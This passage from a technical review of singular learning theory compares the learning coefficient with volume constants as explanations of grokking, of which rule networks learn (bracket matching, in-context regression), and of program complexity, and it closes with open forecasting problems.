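They also found that higher learning rates lowered the peak of λ-hat and reduced the severity of grokking, defined as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a fixed number of epochs. But faster training reduces this gap regardless of the geometry, and they call the connection to λ interpretive.

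Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, compared memorising and generalising networks more directly. For networks that had learned modular addition, λ-hat was close to 8p, twice the theoretical minimum for a single frequency. For the memorising case, they replaced addition with a random commutative operation, which has no rule for the network to learn. On tables of up to 25 by 25, λ-hat then matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset.

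A lookup table thus becomes more complex with every example, while the angle algorithm does not. The two fits cross at p = 10. If memorising always adds one unit per example, the crossover based on λ alone would be at about 8p training pairs, or 424 out of 2,809 for p = 53. This is a rough extrapolation, because the memorising and generalising networks learned different tasks and the calculation ignores the volume constants.

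At p = 53, the networks of Panickssery and Vaintrob used between four and seven frequencies, but their λ-hat values were within about 10% of each other. Larger networks had only slightly higher values, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that λ-hat grew in proportion to width. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, and no one has yet explained the discrepancy.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked λ-hat during training and concluded that it detects the change from memorising to generalising. One reader replied that the curve does not show where generalisation begins and that its rise might simply reflect the falling training loss.

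### Grokking as a phase transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents a theory that doesn't use λ. It considers a network trained with added noise until it reaches equilibrium, so that its weights are a sample from a Bayesian posterior with noise variance σ². Lowering σ² has much the same effect as adding data. In a very wide network with small output weights, the neurons become independent draws from one probability distribution. That distribution depends on how much of the target the whole network has yet to learn, which in turn depends on the neurons, so the theory solves for both together. Physicists call this a mean-field theory.

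For modular addition, the calculation separates into one problem per frequency. If Φ is the squared amplitude of a neuron's weights at some frequency, equal for both inputs, then minus the log probability of Φ is p times

Φ − u a² Φ² + (γ/3) Φ³, with u = 2σ_a² p²/(Kσ⁴)

Here a² starts at 1 and falls as the network learns, σ_a² sets the size of the output weights, and γ is now the strength of an extra penalty on large weights. The first term is the prior's penalty for moving away from zero, and the second is the gain from fitting the target. Rubin and colleagues add the third term because without it the second would favour ever larger weights.

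When u is small, the expression has its lowest value at Φ = 0, and neurons only fluctuate around zero. As u rises, a second minimum appears and eventually becomes as deep as the first. Setting both minima to zero at a² = 1 gives u² = 4γ/3. From that point, some neurons specialise in a frequency while others stay near zero, as water droplets coexist with vapour. Later, nearly all neurons specialise. With K = 1,000 and p = 401, Rubin and colleagues place the start of this mixed phase at σ² ≈ 0.227 and its end at 0.175. Over that interval, the remaining error falls by 30%.

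The location of the transition depends on the added penalty. According to the formula, making γ sixteen times larger would halve the threshold σ². Rubin and colleagues report that a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

This theory treats the whole table of p² pairs as the training set, so no pairs are held out. Before the transition, the network has learned almost none of the target, so the theory does not describe memorisation. The transition is between solutions with different losses, so it is not an example of volume outweighing λ at equal loss. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solve the equations numerically and compare the result with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov.

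Their own training runs use a different task, whose target is a linear function plus a cubic correction. In one experiment with 600 training examples, they reduced the width from 2,800 to 700. Two new groups of specialised neurons appeared, and at width 700 the test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau. Changing the width alone can therefore cause delayed generalisation, at least on that task.

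In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob objects to singular explanations partly on the basis of this kind of analysis. If each neuron is a random draw from one distribution, then to first order every neuron adds the same amount of free energy. That amount is an integral over the distribution and need not be rational, whereas λ always is. The network's answers are still approximately correct because errors in individual neurons average out.

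Vaintrob expects this description to hold until n is exponential in the number of neurons. Unlike Watanabe's theorem, mean-field theory lets the width grow, so each can be correct in its own limit. Under both, λ-hat can be proportional to width, as Cullen and colleagues measured. Vaintrob adds that λ-hat does not level off, contrary to singular learning theory, but the post presents no measurements of this for modular addition. Vaintrob also says that experiments confirm the mean-field predictions, but the training runs of Rubin and colleagues do so only for the cubic task.

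According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence on volume in 2025. Generalising states filled far more of parameter space than memorising ones, yet networks trained with AdamW spent a long time in the smaller, memorising region. If the generalising solution also has the smaller λ, then volume and λ both favour it, and grokking alone cannot show which is responsible.

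### Waiting times and barriers

A favoured solution may still be hard to reach. Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada tested a version of this law on grokking, as well as on the toy model of superposition, with the free-energy difference in place of the barrier.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 of the networks grokked. For those 168, Lakkapragada plotted the log of the waiting time against the free-energy difference, again estimated from the loss and λ-hat. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada considered consistent with the hypothesis, but R² was low, so the difference explained little of the variation. As written, the formula subtracts the later free energy from the earlier one, which predicts an upward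 slope. Elsewhere, Lakkapragada treats the difference as negative, so the plot probably uses the opposite sign.

Even with the sign settled, this is weak evidence. Leaving out the 332 runs that never grokked removes the longest waiting times, and errors in λ-hat obscure any real relationship. With about 1,124 training pairs, an error of 10 in λ-hat shifts the free energy by 70. Most importantly, Lakkapragada did not estimate the barrier itself, leaving that to future work.

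Grokking may not require crossing a high barrier. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that, after fitting the data, a network moves randomly among zero-loss solutions until it enters a wide valley. A random walk needs about L² steps to cover a distance that directed motion covers in L steps. If memorising takes 1,000 steps and the distances are similar, grokking should take about a million steps, which matches the simulation the paper cites.

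*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* also reports that, between memorising and generalising, the number of accessible states does not collapse and the training loss falls steadily. Both findings are evidence against a bottleneck. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports that when networks were disturbed during the plateau, the test-loss barriers between the disturbed and original networks shrank towards zero. However, these barriers do not separate a memorising solution from a generalising one.

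### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The first step is to separate which solution the posterior favours from how long training takes to reach it. An experimenter could start noisy, posterior-sampling runs from both a memorising and a generalising network, using the same training pairs. If all the runs end in the same state, the posterior favours that state. If each run stays where it started, a barrier or slow movement prevents equilibrium, and ordinary training runs are weak evidence about free energy. The experiment would also test whether grokking has a counterpart in the posterior, as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires.

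Near the crossover, two basins of similar free energy should produce some networks that memorise and others that generalise. In the mixed phase described by Rubin and colleagues, specialised and unspecialised neurons instead coexist in the same network. Random-looking frequencies in a trained network would not show that training had reached equilibrium, since competition between frequencies, starting from random initial weights, can produce them without it.

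Measuring λ-hat at many temperatures would show whether a singularity controls the slope. If one does, λ-hat should approach a stable value over a wide range of nβ. If the distribution over neurons changes with the amount of data, λ-hat should keep drifting, much as it does when more modes become visible in the network that learns zero.

Changing the width gives another test. In the mean-field formula with σ_a² fixed, quadrupling the width K halves the noise variance at the transition, so the network needs about twice as much effective data. In a competition between two basins, the log of the crossover sample size is the difference in log C divided by the difference in λ. The crossover sample size therefore stays the same if both differences grow in proportion to width, but rises exponentially with width if only the difference in log C does.

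Varying the prior scale is a cleaner test of volume because λ does not depend on it. With a Gaussian prior, doubling the variance changes the λ part of the comparison exactly as doubling n would. The solutions' distances from the origin also matter. If two solutions' squared weight norms differ by 1,000, raising the prior variance from 1 to 2 shifts their free-energy difference by another 250. Detecting such a shift by sampling would show that C was affecting the outcome. Measuring grokking time under different weight decays would not be enough, because weight decay also changes training speed.

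Adding training pairs and lowering the noise on existing pairs both increase the effective amount of data. Adding pairs also makes the memorising solution more complex, while lowering the noise only makes the posterior penalise errors more heavily. If Panickssery and Vaintrob's λ-hat measurements apply to the memorising basin of a modular-addition network, adding pairs should favour generalisation more than lowering the noise does.

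The waiting time depends much more strongly on temperature if training must cross a barrier than if it wanders randomly. If the barrier is ten times the initial temperature, halving the temperature multiplies the wait by about 22,000, whereas a random walk would take only about twice as long.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes repeating such experiments at several system sizes. A true phase transition should become sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover need not. Its procedure first checks for sharpening, then separately tests whether the transition is first-order, because slow dynamics alone can make generalisation look sudden.

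## Predicting which algorithm a network learns

In modular addition, memorising networks fail on the held-out pairs, so test accuracy shows which kind of solution a network has found. Prediction is harder when two sensible rules agree on all the available data, because a forecaster must then say which rule the network will follow on unfamiliar inputs without having seen it tested on any.

Call the rules A and B, and suppose they fit the training data equally well. Leaving out sampling noise, the log of the posterior odds in favour of A is

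Δλ log n + Δc

where Δλ is λ_B − λ_A and Δc is log(C_A/C_B). Someone who knows only Δλ knows how fast the odds change with n, but not what they are. For example, if Δλ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the first term gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of A. If all we know about the volume constants is that they agree to within a factor of 1,000, the true odds could be anywhere from 100,000 to 1 in favour of A to 10 to 1 against it.

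Each constant has to include every region of parameter space that implements its rule. The list of rules also has to be complete, because a third rule that nobody thought of could hold most of the posterior. Finally, training has to follow the posterior, and the evidence for that is mixed. SGD and Bayesian sampling mostly found the same functions on MNIST, but in the toy model of superposition, training could stay at the 5-gon when the posterior favoured the 6-gon.

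The λ/n law for prediction error assumes that new data come from the training distribution, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs. *From SLT to AIT* derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks without this assumption, and relates the bound to the volumes V(ε).

### Two rules for matching brackets

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet try to control which of two rules a network learns by changing its training data. The networks are small transformers that classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the nesting, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. A network that follows Nested classifies almost all of the omitted sequences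 correctly, while one that follows Equal-Count gets almost all of them wrong.

The task comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that networks trained on the same data cluster around these two rules. The share of networks near each rule depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the random initial weights.

To choose their interventions, Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a training sequence measures how much a trained network's estimated learning coefficient, λ-hat, would change if that sequence received slightly more weight. They did this for 1,024 sequences and 30 of the networks, then compared the three networks that most clearly followed Nested with the three that most clearly followed Equal-Count. Under a linear approximation, and if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the best way to favour Nested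 is to weight each sequence in proportion to

(susceptibility under Equal-Count) − (susceptibility under Nested)

The incorrect sequences with the largest gaps fell into two types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and giving them more weight should raise λ for Nested. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones for most of the sequence. Giving these more weight should raise λ for Equal-Count.

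The original training set had 200,000 sequences, half of them correct. For the Almost Nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 new almost-nested ones. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 new almost-equal ones. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

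| Training set | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ-hat | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Raise λ for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Raise λ for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

After the first intervention, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as intended. The second moved the average in the intended direction, but only about half of the networks learned Nested, if most still followed one rule or the other. It was meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but it made Nested simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. They attribute the difference in strength between the two interventions to the rarity of almost-nested sequences, since random generation produces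 about 500 of them in every 100,000, compared with 3,700 almost-equal ones.

A second experiment re-weighted the training text of a three-million-parameter language model to control the formation of its induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Giving the relevant tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. But this circuit lowers the loss, so the experiment does not show how training chooses between solutions of equal loss.

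### Could volume explain the bracket results?

Wang and Murfet use the learning coefficient to explain which algorithm the network learns in the bracket experiment. However, changing how often each sequence appears can change the basin's volume without changing the exact coefficient.

Near a solution that fits every sequence perfectly, the excess loss is a weighted sum of nonnegative losses on individual sequences. If a new dataset changes each sequence's weight by at most a factor of r in either direction, the excess loss also changes by at most a factor of r everywhere. The new volume at tolerance ε therefore lies between the old V(ε/r) and the old V(rε). Both bounds have the same exponent, so λ stays the same, but the volume constant C can change by a factor of up to r^λ.

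This argument assumes that both datasets draw on the same sequences and that the network reaches an exact minimum on each. Real training only approximates both conditions. The added sequences were mostly absent from the original finite training set, so they could impose new constraints, but the posterior can shift without a change in λ.

The sampling estimate λ-hat can still rise, because it measures the effective dimension at one scale. Wang and Murfet set the effective sample size nβ to 100 and the localising strength γ to 500, so a direction needs a curvature of 5 to make half of its full contribution to λ-hat. Their Almost Nested dataset made almost-nested sequences about 70 times as common among the incorrect sequences. Suppose only these sequences constrain some direction, and its curvature rises from 0.1 to 7. Its contribution to λ stays at 1/2, but its contribution to λ-hat rises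 from 0.01 to 0.29, and the basin narrows in that direction by a factor of about 8. In this case, λ-hat correctly predicts which solution loses posterior weight, but it does so by detecting a change in volume.

If training samples from the posterior and about 31% of the original networks learned Nested, the free energies of the two rules differ by only 0.8. With 200,000 training sequences, a difference of 0.07 in λ would produce that gap. Estimates of λ are rarely so precise (even in the 18-parameter toy model, their standard deviation was often close to 1). Either the terms for λ and C almost cancel in this task, or the networks learned different rules for another reason, such as random initial weights that send runs to different basins regardless of free energy.

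Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior is a hypothesis, and they count their results as further evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger with a control dataset enriched with equally rare sequences that have no susceptibility gap. Adding tens of thousands of examples of one kind also changes the gradients, and that alone could change which rule a network learns first.

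### Strategies that come and go during training

Two studies of in-context learning try to predict when a network will switch strategies. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. For instance, the input may contain pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new x whose y the network has to predict.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained networks with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 such pairs. Each sequence followed one rule from a fixed set of M. A network can memorise the set and work out which rule applies, or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules outside the set. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

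Networks trained with up to 128 rules ended close to the memorising strategy, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks trained with between 16 and 128 rules first moved towards ridge regression and later moved away from it. With 128 rules, the error on new rules was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000 and then rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off in which ridge regression has the higher loss but the smaller λ, so the posterior favours ridge regression at first and memorisation later. They measured complexity with the estimate λ-hat. As M increased, λ-hat for memorising networks rose, passing the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge phase began to appear. Above 32 rules it unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that the networks memorised incompletely.

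They did not fit a constant or predict the step at which a switch would happen. Their formula also implies that the networks should eventually stop using ridge regression for every finite M, but with many rules they never did. They could not determine whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, or a difference between training and Bayesian inference.

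Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into numerical predictions. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. In each, they described a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

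γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (log 2)(K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

where ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss. K is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. This length is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with several standard tools and used the smallest result.

They fitted the three parameters α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks, using checkpoints from 11 runs. The fitted formula predicted outputs closely, including in conditions they had left out of the fit. Its mean R² was 0.97 for linear regression, and its mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. It also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The observed times agreed except at the last two points, where the networks switched more slowly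 than predicted.

The complexity term in this formula does not depend on N, so it acts like a difference in volume constants, and the formula has no λ log n term. Carroll and colleagues instead keep only the λ log n term. Wurgaft and colleagues call the two forms relatively similar, but the forms make different predictions about early training. With only the λ log n term, the log odds in favour of memorising are nΔL − Δλ log n, where Δλ is now the extra complexity of memorising. These odds fall until n = Δλ/ΔL and then rise. If the switch to memorising happens at ten million sequences, the odds start to rise at about 620,000. If the complexity term is constant, they rise from the beginning.

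In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks moved slowly towards memorising even when trained on many tasks, contrary to an earlier claim that such networks only move closer to generalising. A constant predicts this movement. But their model applies only once the network no longer uses other simple strategies, such as always giving the average answer, and a turning point could have occurred before then.

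The formula predicts the networks' behaviour well, but this does not show that compressed length measures volume in parameter space or establish how the weights are distributed. Changing the fitted parameter β can greatly change the penalty for memorising. For example, if the two programs take 10,000 and 1,000 bits, the penalty is 9,000 bits when β is 1 and 68 bits when β is 1/2. The fitted β also fell exponentially as the networks became wider, so a forecast for a new architecture needs new measurements. In an ordinary posterior, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, not N^(1−α) as in the formula.

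Neither study provides direct evidence on whether volume can outweigh λ, because the two strategies have different losses. But they show that, for this kind of switch, each half of the complexity term can plausibly explain the same behaviour.

### Short code and error-tolerant code

For computer programs, length and λ favour different solutions in some simple cases. *Programs as Singularities* studies Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A universal machine simulates another machine by reading its code. The paper allows read errors in this code, so each entry becomes a probability distribution over symbols. Ordinary programs are then points in a continuous parameter space, and a program that solves the task has a local learning coefficient.

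The learning coefficient λ depends on how read errors affect the output. An entry that the computation never uses adds nothing to λ, and an entry where a single error can change the output adds at most 1/2. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different λ. With enough data, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ. With less data, the lower-order terms may matter, and the posterior can favour a program that is wrong on some inputs if its λ is small enough.

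*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) uses the same setting to argue that a preference for small λ is not just a preference for short code. If a program still gives the right output after s errors in reading an entry, that entry adds at most 1/(s+2) to λ. A program can tolerate these errors by repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote, which usually makes it slower and may make its code longer.

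Troiani and Murfet show where code length can enter the free energy. They study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each program a weight of 2^(−length). For data from a suitable statistical model, the negative log probability under this distribution is at most the usual free energy expansion plus a constant. That constant includes the length of a program that samples from the model, so the length term stays fixed as n grows, while the λ term grows with log n. The result is only an upper bound and does not rank programs.

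Suppose two programs solve a task and both depend on four entries that can be misread. Each entry has its own error probability e, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The short program reads each entry once. The tolerant program reads each entry three times and takes a majority vote, which requires 12 extra bits of error-free code. For each program, let the excess loss be the sum of the squared probabilities of getting each entry wrong.

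For the short program, each entry contributes e² to the loss, and λ is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The majority vote fails with probability of about 3e², so each entry of the tolerant program contributes about 9e⁴, and λ is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Integrating over the error probabilities, and including the factor of 2^12 for the extra code, gives

odds for the short program ≈ 8.2 × 4,096 / n

At n = 1,000, the short program leads by about 30 to 1, although its λ is twice as large. The tolerant program overtakes it at a little over 30,000 samples and leads by about 30 to 1 at a million. Without the 12 extra bits, the tolerant program would take the lead at about eight samples.

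If the voting code is also subject to read errors, and its twelve extra entries each add 1/2 to λ, the tolerant program's λ would rise from 1 to 7 and the short program would lead at every realistic n. With that much extra code, voting lowers λ only if it protects more than 24 entries. Whether a program's length counts towards the constant or λ therefore depends on which of its parts can vary continuously. Nearly everything in a neural network can, so there is no simple way to calculate either quantity from the length of an algorithm's description.

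### Why the learning coefficient is still a useful guide

A forecaster using C has to choose a prior, because ordinary training does not supply one. The distribution of the initial weights and the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay are both candidates, but they can give very different volumes for the same solution. The learning coefficient λ avoids this problem because it does not depend on the coordinates or on the exact prior, as long as the prior is smooth and positive.

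The learning coefficient is also much easier to estimate than a difference in free energy. According to Wang and Murfet, researchers have already estimated it for models with about a billion parameters. Its rankings have been reasonably accurate so far in the toy model of superposition, the linear-regression transformers and the bracket task, although in the first two much of the predictive power comes from the loss.

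Large differences in λ are also hard for volume to outweigh in a small network. With 200,000 samples, a difference of 10 changes the free energy by about 122 units, so the solution with the higher λ would need a volume constant about 10^53 times larger to compensate. In a network as large as Pythia 31M, however, even a 0.1% difference in log volume would be more than enough.

A forecaster can also avoid estimating the constants C by predicting how the odds change as data is added. If both basins follow their volume laws, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by 10^Δλ, whatever the values of C. For Δλ = 1/2, that is a factor of about 3. We could then predict that a rule will become more common as the dataset grows, even without knowing how common it is now.

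### What a real prediction would contain

Levine poses several open problems that would make these ideas precise. One is whether the solutions with the smallest λ implement an algorithm that people can recognise. The task is addition modulo an odd number p, and each neuron in the network adds one entry from each of two lookup tables, squares the sum and writes a vector to the output. With at least 2p − 1 neurons, the network can fit all the data exactly using one frequency per neuron, as in the angle algorithm. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a fixed ball around such a solution, every exact fit with the smallest λ also uses one frequency per neuron, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons.

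A proof would connect λ to a mechanism that researchers can read from the weights, but it would not be enough to predict which solution training finds. Another kind of exact fit could have a slightly larger λ but a much larger volume, and so hold most of the posterior at the n in question. In this problem, the training set also contains all p² pairs, so these fits agree on every possible input.

Another of Levine's problems concerns the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent in deep linear networks. These networks learn in stages, pausing near saddle points before each drop in the loss. The usual definition of λ fails at a saddle because the loss falls in some directions. The problem is to find the right replacement definition and to prove or refute that the redefined λ rises each time the loss drops.

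Levine's forecasting problem about proxy goals is based on a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. In Levine's one-dimensional version, a two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The task is to calculate the probability, over random initial weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is not at the right-hand end. The answer should be a function of ε, the network's width and how it receives its input.

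The algorithm that a linear policy learns is known, and it depends on the input encoding but not on the initial weights. The same is true of certain infinitely wide networks under extra assumptions. For networks of finite width, the problem is open for every ε, even when the width is two and the coin is always on the right.

The free energy formula could supply a candidate answer. Suppose that n is 10,000 and ε is 0, so that "move right" and "go to the coin" fit equally well, and that "go to the coin" has a λ smaller by 1/2 but "move right" has a volume constant 1,000 times larger. Using λ alone, the predicted probability of "move right" is about 1%. Including the constants raises it to 91%. If each episode that contradicts "move right" adds 1 to that rule's total loss, three such episodes are enough to make "go to the coin" more probable. A few hundred training runs at each ε could distinguish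 these forecasts. If neither matched the observed frequencies, the most likely reasons would be a wrong estimate of the constants, a missing third rule, or training that does not follow the posterior.
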